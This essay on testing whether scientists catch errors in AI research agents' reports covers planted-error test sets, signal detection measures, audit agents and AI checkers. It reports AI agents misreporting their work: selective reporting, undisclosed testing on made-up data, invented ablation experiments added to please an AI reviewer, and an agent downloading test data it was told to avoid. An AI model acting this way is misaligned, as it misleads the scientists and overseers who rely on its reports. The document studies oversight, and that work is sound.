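| Share of results that are wrong | Results needed to find 96 wrong ones | Expert hours to grade them |
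|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 960 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 3,840 |
| 2% | 4,800 | 9,600 |

If each scientist judges 30 results from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, most will see one wrong result or none, so the study needs 160 scientists.

Evaluators can avoid this by planting errors. If they put 6 wrong results among each scientist's 30, 16 scientists would supply 96 judgements of wrong results. In practice they need more, because the formula assumes independent judgements, and a careful person tends to catch more errors than a hasty one. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong results per scientist and r is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With m = 6 and r = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so the study needs 144 judgements and therefore 24 scientists, still far fewer than 160.

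Errors are more common in such a test set than in ordinary use, which can change how carefully scientists check. A scientist who finds two errors in her first ten results may start checking everything, which she wouldn't do with an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose scientists accept 40% of the wrong results in the test but would accept 70% in ordinary use. Among 1,000 ordinary results, 20 of them wrong, we would expect scientists to accept 8 errors based on the test, but they would actually accept 14.

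How much a high error rate changes people's behaviour probably depends on whether they notice the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had lay people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Some participants had a helpful assistant, which argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and others had an unhelpful one, which argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

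The questions were hard enough that people without help got about half of them right, so participants had little chance of noticing when the assistant was wrong. Scientists who open a cited paper or rerun the code can find such errors themselves. Planted errors are therefore most likely to make scientists more vigilant if they were already checking.

### Errors that AI systems make by themselves

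Planted errors should resemble the ones that AI agents make. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for four failures in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine learning studies and write them up. It used an invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training.

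- Poorly chosen benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard dataset for testing a method. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each one, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.
- Data leakage, which means letting the test data influence training. Neither system did this. But Luo and colleagues had secretly corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%, and The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. It had tested its method on part of the data or on data it had made up, and its papers didn't always disclose this.
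- Metric misuse, or choosing a measure of success because it flatters the method. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first.
- Selective reporting, or running several studies and reporting the one with the best test result. Both systems did this. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidate studies, so that the weakest in training had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 picked that one 49% of the time. It had never picked it before the reversal.

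They then tested whether an AI classifier could detect these failures. For each failure, the classifier judged 200 projects, half of them flawed, first from the paper alone and then from the paper plus the system's logs and code.

| Failure | Flawed projects flagged: paper alone | Flawed projects flagged: with logs and code | Sound projects flagged: paper alone | Sound projects flagged: with logs and code |
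|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The classifier was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed projects it flagged with the share of its flags that were right, rose from 0.48 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

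A test set in which half the projects are flawed makes these flags look more useful than they would be in practice. If 20 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the classifier with full access would flag about 16 of them, but also about 294 of the 980 sound ones. Only about 5% of its flags would be right, compared with 72% in the balanced test.

The classifier was an AI model, so these results don't show how well scientists would do, but they suggest that a scientist who receives only the paper may have no way to find some of the faults. A test that withholds the logs measures what scientists accept when they can't check. That is worth knowing, but accepting a fault they had no way to find shouldn't count as carelessness.

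Another natural error is reporting experiments that never took place. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. They compared three of the resulting papers with the code and the recorded results. All the cited works existed, though some were irrelevant. The papers also described patterns that their figures didn't show, and some reported extra experiments that the system never ran, although its instructions prohibited this.

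The invented experiments tended to appear in supporting analyses, which readers are less likely to look at than the main results. During development, an AI reviewer sometimes criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. The system often responded by making some up, and its review score improved. Stricter instructions and a clearer summary of the real results reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

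Miyai and colleagues also describe an error that specialists would recognise but others might miss. The task was to tell familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The system's code adjusted the scores within each batch of images, but each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the adjustment produced a false improvement. The code ran, and the reported number matched its output.

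For literature summaries, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) lists errors that specialists found in AI answers about scholarly papers. The errors include wrong parameters or terminology in an otherwise correct answer, misread figures and equations, and omissions. One answer can contain several of them.

Collections of natural errors have their own bias, because they contain only errors that somebody found. If referees catch most wrong numbers but few missing experiments, the collection will be mostly wrong numbers. Checking papers against code and logs, as Miyai and colleagues did, reduces this bias. Natural errors can also be too rare to fill a test set. Luo and colleagues had to insert data leakage and metric misuse by hand to get enough examples for their classifier.

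### Planting errors in real papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors. The first version of the test was too easy for the models, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as altering it, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

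The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so different systems missed different errors. The seven that none caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure, and no system flagged that some measures might be unreported.

Omissions matter for research agents too. A report that leaves out nine failed runs can consist entirely of true sentences.

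Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the ones that matched no planted error were correct. Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, so part of their advantage may come from flagging almost everything. An AI judge matched the comments to the planted errors. Litvak checked only some of the matches and didn't verify all 100 errors by hand.

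Planted errors may also differ from real ones in kind and in how common each kind is. Suppose a reader catches 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. If the test set contains 80 wrong numbers and 20 omissions, the reader catches 76% of the errors. If the errors in real papers are 40% wrong numbers and 60% omissions, the same reader catches only 48% of them.

Litvak suggests correcting the number of errors found in real papers by how often systems catch planted errors of the same type. If systems catch 10% of the planted errors of some type and find 5 such errors in real papers, the true number is probably about 50. Someone has to confirm that the 5 are genuine, and the correction fails for types that no system catches.

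Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues solved some of these problems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers from astrophysics and machine learning, but spread them over three altered copies of each paper, so that a copy usually contained only four. They left a fourth copy without planted errors to estimate how often reviewers flagged something correct. They also graded the errors by severity.

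| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value | A method credited to a paper that didn't use it | The opposite of the cited conclusion |
| Numbers | A small mismatch between abstract and text | Two digits swapped | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A wrong sign on a minor term | A wrong operation | An equation whose units don't match |
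| General | A typo | Methods that don't fit the results | An abstract that contradicts the paper |

Zubeldia and colleagues warn that the levels are not comparable across error types, so a subtle citation error may be much harder to find than a subtle numerical one. On the astrophysics papers, their own system, which always opens the cited works, caught 47% of the citation errors, while none of the others caught more than 27%. The advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

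For scientists, most of the subtle errors in the table would test proofreading more than judgement. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) makes a similar point about physics, where anyone can find a flipped sign by checking the algebra, without understanding the subject. It recommends errors that agree with the rest of the calculation but are physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside the conditions in which it holds. *FLAWS* (2025) plants errors that undermine a paper's main claims, instead of working from a fixed list. This avoids inconsequential errors, though some AI models occasionally refused to write the errors requested.

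A convincing error also has to be consistent. If evaluators change a 20% fall to 12% in the text but not in the table, a reader can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about proteins. To plant a wrong result, evaluators have to change every number, figure and conclusion that depends on it.

### Checking the planted errors

Evaluators can't assume that an altered sentence is wrong. Wang and colleagues had people check whether each of their altered science answers was both plausible and false. In the final batch of 400, only 57% to 58% passed. At that rate, evaluators have to write about 175 altered answers to get 100 usable errors. Three annotators who checked the same 100 answers agreed in about 73% of pairwise comparisons, so a single checker isn't enough. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields and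 manually audited 40 of the errors, ten of each type.

The unaltered text needs checking too, since published papers already contain mistakes. Abram distinguishes four outcomes when a reader reviews a paper with a planted error: the reader finds the planted error, finds an error that was already there, flags something correct, or misses the planted error. An automatic scorer given only the planted error counts the discovery of any other error as a false alarm, which penalises the most careful readers. Experts therefore need to examine every objection that doesn't match the planted error before anyone calculates a score.

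### Separating wording from correctness

Evaluators can't use the errors an agent makes naturally to tell whether good writing leads scientists to accept them, because the writing and the content vary together. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 on one problem in economic theory in three ways: a single careful pass, a debate with a second model that tried to refute each claim, and a multi-agent project with a reviewer. The single pass looked the most finished and was the least verified. One example can't show how common this is, but if it is common, scientists who accept polished work will also accept unverified work, and an evaluator won't know whether the writing or the content persuaded them.

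A two-by-two design separates the two features. Evaluators write four versions of each claim, and each scientist sees only one of them.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Drug slows memory loss in mice, see cited paper. | Drug slows memory loss in patients, see cited paper. |
| Polished | As the cited paper demonstrates, the drug slows the progression of memory loss in mice. | As the cited paper demonstrates, the drug slows the progression of memory loss in patients. |

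The evaluators rotate the versions so different scientists see the same claim in different forms and no version has easier topics than the others. The next table shows three possible results. The gap is the share of right claims accepted minus the share of wrong claims accepted.

| Effect of polish | Plain: right and wrong claims accepted | Polished: right and wrong claims accepted | Gap when plain | Gap when polished |
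|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists accept more of everything | 80%, 40% | 90%, 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Errors become harder to notice | 80%, 40% | 80%, 70% | 40 | 10 |
| Claims become easier to check | 80%, 40% | 90%, 30% | 40 | 60 |

An evaluator who tested only wrong claims would see more errors accepted in both of the first two cases, and couldn't tell a greater willingness to accept claims in general from a loss of judgement. An evaluator who measured only overall acceptance would miss the third case if half the claims were wrong, because average acceptance would be 60% with either wording.

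Comparing two wordings takes more data than estimating one rate. To estimate the difference in rates between polished and plain errors to within 10 percentage points, evaluators need about 192 judgements of wrong claims in each wording, or about 64 scientists if each judges three wrong claims per wording.

The hardest part is polishing a claim without changing its meaning. An editor who removes "may" from "the treatment may lower the protein" can turn a true claim into a false one. Experts who don't know the purpose of the study should confirm that the plain and polished versions make the same claim. Polish also involves several features, including length, expressed confidence, explanations and citations. Evaluators who change all of them at once can measure their combined effect but can't tell which ones matter.

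### What experiments on wording have found

The clearest experiment on length and confidence used lay people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took answers from three AI models that are now old and had the models present each answer in nine ways, without changing the answer itself. Each version began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. In this part of the study, 179 US residents recruited online estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

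People rated answers as more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the first pattern in the table above, in which people accept more answers, both right and wrong, although here they could barely tell the two apart with any wording.

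The models' internal confidence was more informative, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. In a simulation that kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Jones and colleagues, who also studied lay people, compared the effect of conversing with an AI to that of a hint stating only which answer the AI recommended. Conversations were substantially more persuasive, but participants more readily accepted true claims than false ones only in conversation, and only when they had been confident in their first answer. Conversations differ from hints in many ways besides style, since they include reasons and answers to objections, so this result reflects persuasion as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of style.

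People without specialist knowledge may have little except the wording by which to judge an explanation. Experts can compare it with what they know, and the evidence from them is less clear. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The last two columns cover cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were both right or both wrong.

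| Format | Average length in words | Cases where GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 | 5 of 20 | 90% | 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 209 | 7 of 20 | 88% | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 4 of 20 | 91% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses no more often with the step-by-step format than with the brief one, even though it was three times as long. They followed far more wrong diagnoses with the list, which was about as long as the step-by-step reasoning. For these experts, length alone doesn't seem to have made errors convincing. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians can check the reasoning, whereas a list of five diagnoses discourages them from considering others.

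The comparison is rough because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, and the percentages for wrong advice are based on only a few cases each. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, but it showed no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. It still did better in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

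Experts can also accept errors that come without any prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Each suggestion was just a category on a standard scale. The first 10 were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

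The dermatologists described earlier mostly ignored a simulated AI, unlike the radiologists. One reason may be that the dermatologists had only been told the AI was accurate, while the radiologists had seen it be right ten times in a row. Anyone evaluating a research agent should therefore decide whether scientists see its errors from the start or only after a run of good results. The second is closer to how scientists would use a tool they had come to rely on.

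There is less evidence about scientific writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to others, mainly because of textual properties such as readability, not their beliefs about AI. This is consistent with smooth text attracting less scrutiny, but an abstract that reads well may simply need less editing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. None of the studies of professionals above varied polish while keeping the content the same, so how strongly polish affects scientists is unknown.

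### A recipe for the test set

Suppose evaluators want to test 24 scientists, each of whom reads an agent's report with 30 claims. The following mix is a reasonable start.

| Claims in each report | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right and ordinary | 18 | A correctly cited finding from a trial |
| Right but suspicious | 6 | A surprising result that the data support |
| Wrong | 6 | A trial in patients that was an experiment in mice |

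The wrong claims come from a pool of 24, with six of each type: citations that don't support the claim, faulty data or analysis, missing steps or results, and experiments that never took place. Each has a correct version, which goes to the scientists who don't get the wrong one. Six scientists judge each wrong claim, giving 144 judgements overall but only 36 per type, so the acceptance rate for each type has a margin of error of at least 16 percentage points. The study can therefore estimate the overall acceptance rate but will detect only large differences between types. If the evaluation is about proofs, the pool should include arguments that skip the hardest step, as many of the AI solutions in First Proof did.

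A pilot with a few scientists is the best way to judge how hard the errors are to catch. Errors that everyone catches add little to the test, as Litvak discovered. An error that nobody catches is worth keeping only if an independent expert, told where to look and using the same papers, data, code and logs as the scientists, can confirm it. Otherwise scientists lose marks for missing something they couldn't have found. It also helps to record the minimum a reader must do to expose each error, such as reading the sentence, comparing it with a table, opening the cited paper or rerunning the code. This record means the same thing for every type of error, unlike a label such as "subtle".

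Without correct claims that look suspicious, a scientist could score well by rejecting whatever looks odd, and evaluators may mistake that general suspicion for skill. Such claims could include an unexpected result that holds up, an awkwardly worded but accurate sentence, or a reference that supports the claim despite its misleading title. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studied AI-assisted writing, scored both missed errors and needless doubt about error-free output. Participants were right more often about tasks that contained errors than about tasks that didn't, so false suspicion was a real part of their mistakes.

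Six wrong claims in 30 is a 20% error rate, probably well above that of a good agent. Evaluators with the resources should give a second group reports with only 1 or 2 wrong claims and compare how often the two groups accept the same errors. If the second group accepts many more, the main result underestimates the risk in ordinary use. Evaluators shouldn't announce the number of errors because, as Abram points out, searching for an error you know exists is much easier than reviewing a paper and deciding whether anything is wrong. A neutral instruction, such as asking scientists to mark the claims they would use in their own work, is closer to the real task. Scientists also shouldn't learn the correct answers until they have finished, since feedback changes how people treat later advice.

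Not telling participants about planted errors is deception, so it needs ethical approval and careful debriefing. Jones and colleagues said on the consent form that the study involved some deception and would be fully explained at the end. When debriefing scientists, evaluators should first ask whether they suspected planted errors, because those who did may have checked more than usual. Evaluators should then show each scientist every wrong claim she saw, including those she rejected, with the correct version and the evidence for it. Otherwise, a scientist reading in her own field might remember a false finding a year later and forget that it came from a test.

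## Measuring how scientists check AI results

A test set shows which errors a scientist accepts, but not whether she looked for them. Suppose she accepts an AI's claim that a drug slows memory loss in patients, when the cited paper studied mice. She may never have opened the paper, or she may have opened it and overlooked the word "mice". A reminder to open sources would help in the first case but probably not in the second. Questionnaires don't separate the two cases either. A third of CoSLR's users reported high trust in unchecked output, but nobody observed what they would check.

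### What evaluators can observe

Evaluators can record five things while a scientist works through an agent's report.

| Observation | How to record it | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Browser log or screen recording | Whether she read the relevant passage |
| Code rerun | Log of commands | Faults in the data, which a rerun repeats |
| Time per claim | Timestamps | Whether she was thinking, confused or interrupted |
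| Errors located and explained | Her written reason for each objection | Doubts she didn't write down |
| False alarms | Right claims that she rejects | Valid objections that aren't in the answer key |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates having access to a sign of trouble, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. Evaluators can use these stages to work out why a person didn't catch an error.

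The quick reader accepted 16 of the agent's 20 wrong claims. Suppose a screen recording shows that she opened the necessary evidence for 6 of the 20, rejected 4 of those and accepted 2. Then 14 of the errors in her paper come from not opening the evidence, and 2 from opening it and missing the problem. If she had opened the evidence for all 20 and caught errors at the same rate, she would have found about 13. That estimate is probably too high, since she may have opened the sources that already looked suspicious. Still, she seems to need training less than she needs time or a reason to check.

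A scientist's written reasons matter too. If she rejects the protein result because a 20% fall "seems large", she has made the right decision but missed the actual fault, which is that the instrument recorded failed readings as zeros. She might accept a report of a 5% fall with the same fault. Evaluators can score separately how many faulty results scientists reject and how many of the faults they explain correctly.

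More checking doesn't always lead to better decisions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. Their average accuracy was 73% to 74%, about what they would have achieved by copying GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, the research left them more confident in its answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people found support for some statements in the answer and took it as support for the conclusion.

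The participants were lay people using an old model on questions chosen to be hard for them. A scientist in her own field would know better which statement to test. But the result is a good reason not to measure success by minutes spent or pages opened.

### What ten experts checked without prompting

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* describes how ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center checked an AI system's answers about papers they had written. Each participant chose three papers and asked the system 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought was wrong. They then went through the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

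All ten experts carefully checked the answers about their own work against the papers, and they were strict about numbers, figures and equations. But when the system gave full citations, only one expert checked them without prompting. The others noticed wrong citations by accident, if at all. One noticed a mistake in the spelling or details of a citation only because it involved the expert's own name.

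| Type of error | Experts who reported it unprompted | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missing references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The checklist added a lot for citations but little for errors the experts already looked for. (The paper's table lists eight experts for citations, but its text names only five.) Part of the gain may come from reading the answers a second time, since no group reread them without a checklist. The system used Mixtral, an old and fairly small model that often made up page numbers and journal names. Newer systems do this less, so a similar study today would need to test whether experts notice when a real citation doesn't support its claim.

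The experts had the knowledge to find these errors but didn't look for them. Evaluators therefore need to run a first session without asking scientists to look for errors. They can then ask them to look in a second session, to find out which errors the scientists were able to find.

A checklist also needs the right questions. Half of Recchia's freelancers received a list of AI-written questions to research, and they did no better than the rest. Experts judged that only about 40% of those questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Length is also a problem, since the ten experts found the 34 questions tiring.

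### Reviewing with an audit agent

An audit agent is an AI agent that searches the records of another agent's work and answers questions about them. A scientist could ask it where the 20% fall in the protein came from, and it could point to the line of code that averaged the zeros.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help makes people better at finding errors. The AI research agent of the same name saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers took one of its projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and had AI write it up as a paper. They then planted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Language models proposed 75 errors, and the researchers kept 36 after removing the easy ones, the duplicates and those that were almost impossible to find in the time available.

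Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four of them, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's records and an audit agent that could read those records but not change anything.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Average findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |
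| Average planted errors found, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large. In the first group, one reviewer found one planted error and the other three found none. The reviewers with an audit agent didn't just copy its objections. One got the agent to withdraw a statistical objection by pointing to a figure that contradicted it.

The study had only eight participants, though, so one unusually good reviewer could change the average of a group of four a great deal. Even if all four people with audit agents found more errors than anyone in the other group, a split that clean would arise by chance in 2 of the 70 possible ways of dividing the eight people into these two groups. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

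The study also can't show how much of the gain came from the audit agent, how much from the logs, and how much from having any AI at all. The first group was not allowed any AI tools, including chatbots and coding assistants, although its members could search the code by keyword. They also lacked the logs, which they may have needed to confirm some of the errors. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding agent would help separate these effects, and would probably be closer to how machine-learning researchers work now.

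Queen and colleagues developed the system they were testing, selected the errors and designed the interface. An AI model matched each finding to the list of planted errors without being told which group the finding came from, and it gave the same result in all five runs for 53 of the 54 findings. The scoring is therefore less of a concern than the choice of errors and comparison group. An independent team could repeat the study with errors the developers hadn't seen.

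Even the better group missed about nine in ten of the planted errors. Reviewers had one hour to find 36 errors, or less than two minutes per error, and would presumably have found more with more time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. Those trials used different papers and errors, so the figures don't show that the audit group did worse than ordinary referees, but they suggest that any single review is unlikely to catch most errors.

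Some of the findings that matched no planted error (20 in the first group and 19 in the second) may be real errors, because an AI agent did the research and the paper may have contained mistakes that nobody planted. An audit agent found a serious error in this project when it discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Queen and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the source and reran the rest.

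### The records make the difference for AI auditors

Queen and colleagues also ran an automated test. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. AI auditors labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The best auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the agent's records and 0.268 when it had only the report.

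The low score of 0.268 means that the report alone gave the auditor few grounds for objecting. An auditor that labelled all 50 claims as misrepresented would score higher, at 0.67, but "uncertain" counted as a miss, and an auditor without evidence has good reason to be uncertain. Luo and colleagues' classifier also performed at chance level until it had the logs and code.

Auditors can still miss problems when the evidence is hard to find in the records. They did less well with the records of Kosmos and of a general coding agent. In one case, the Kosmos report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file for the true number. The coding agent's final report dropped an earlier warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission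 because the evidence was scattered over several experiments.

Like rerunning code, an audit can show that a report misstates what the agent did, but even with well-organised records it will confirm a faulty analysis unless someone questions the method. In a genetics project, a later audit with DiscoveryAgent's records did catch such a fault, finding that the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. This grouping made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion.

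### Separating the ability to spot errors from the readiness to object

The audit group reported more findings as well as more correct ones. A reviewer who objects to everything will find every error, so the number of correct findings alone doesn't show how well a reviewer can tell wrong claims from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this ability from a general readiness to object.

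Suppose two scientists read the agent's report, which contains 20 wrong claims and 80 right ones. Scientist A flags 4 of the wrong claims and 4 of the right ones. Scientist B flags 10 of the wrong claims and 17 of the right ones. The hit rate H is the share of wrong claims a scientist flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right claims they flag.

- A: H = 4/20 = 20%, F = 4/80 = 5%
- B: H = 10/20 = 50%, F = 17/80 = 21%

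The theory assumes that each claim arouses some suspicion and that wrong claims arouse more on average than correct ones. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of claim. A scientist flags a claim when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A high c means that she flags a claim only when she is very suspicious of it.

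d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(5%) = −1.64. For A, d' = −0.84 − (−1.64) = 0.80 and c = (0.84 + 1.64) / 2 = 1.24. For B, d' = 0 − (−0.80) = 0.80 and c = (0 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.40.

The two scientists are equally good at telling wrong claims from right ones, but B objects more readily. The table adds the careful scientist from earlier sections, who is better than either of them at telling wrong claims from right ones.

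| | A | B | Careful scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Right claims flagged | 4 of 80 | 17 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.93 |
| Criterion c | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 73 | 94 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 20 | 27 | 6 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong claim costs 3 | 52 | 47 | 10 |

A is more accurate than B, with 80 correct decisions against 73. But A accepts 16 wrong claims and rejects 4 right ones, while B accepts 10 wrong claims and rejects 17 right ones. If accepting a wrong claim does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 16k + 4 for A and 10k + 17 for B, so B is preferable when k is above about 2.2. k is surely higher than that for a claim that will support a clinical trial, but it may well be lower for a list of ideas to try on a free afternoon.

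Accuracy can even reward a scientist for hardly checking. With four right claims for every wrong one, the threshold that minimises the total cost is

best c = ln(4 / k) / d'.

For a scientist with a d' of 0.80 and k = 1, this gives a best c of 1.73. She should flag only about 2 of the wrong claims and 1 of the right ones, making her barely more accurate than someone who accepts the whole report. With k = 3, the best c is 0.36, close to B's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that two AI aids can lead to equal performance but shift people's thresholds, and therefore their errors, in different ways.

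If a scientist flags no right claims, the false-alarm rate is 0 and d' cannot be calculated, because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of claims. With this correction, a perfect reader has a d' of about 4.5 on a test with 20 wrong and 80 right claims, but about 3.5 on a test with 6 wrong and 24 right. Scores from tests of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

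A single reader's d' is also imprecise. The 95% interval for A runs from about 0 to 1.6, so ranking individuals requires many more than 20 wrong claims. Comparing groups is more realistic, as long as the analysis accounts for differences between people.

The sign of c depends on what a study counts as a signal. Here a low or negative c means a readiness to object, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative c means a readiness to accept the AI's advice. That paper also finds that people should lean toward accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and toward rejecting it when the AI is less accurate.

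### Checking with a second AI

A second AI can open every cited paper and rerun every script, which few scientists have time to do. The systems in Litvak's test together caught 93 of 100 planted errors. Scientists may be tempted to let one AI check another and read only what the second one flags.

How an AI checks a paper depends heavily on its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the same astrophysics papers with two different prompts. It found 29% of the planted errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and 61% when given detailed instructions, using the same model and tools. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations, compared with none for the short request. Even then, it never fetched a cited paper, although it had access to them. Much like the ten experts, it checked the numbers but accepted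 the citations without checking them.

Some kinds of objection are also much less reliable than others. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to the unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to the machine-learning papers. For general issues, such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract, 3% of objections were false. A scientist who knows only that a checker has a low overall false-alarm rate may waste a lot of time on its mathematical objections.

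A checker's threshold for approving work can shift for reasons unrelated to the work's quality. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong. The evidence stayed the same, but some recommendations came with an account of how carefully another AI had checked them. The models rejected more correct recommendations when they saw this account.

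| Account of the checking | Accuracy | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

Accuracy fell by 10 points, although the models were no worse at distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones. The change came mainly from three of the five models. Many of the false rejections occurred because the models couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always easy to see, so the experiment can't show whether a confident account would hide an error that takes work to find, as fluent errors usually do.

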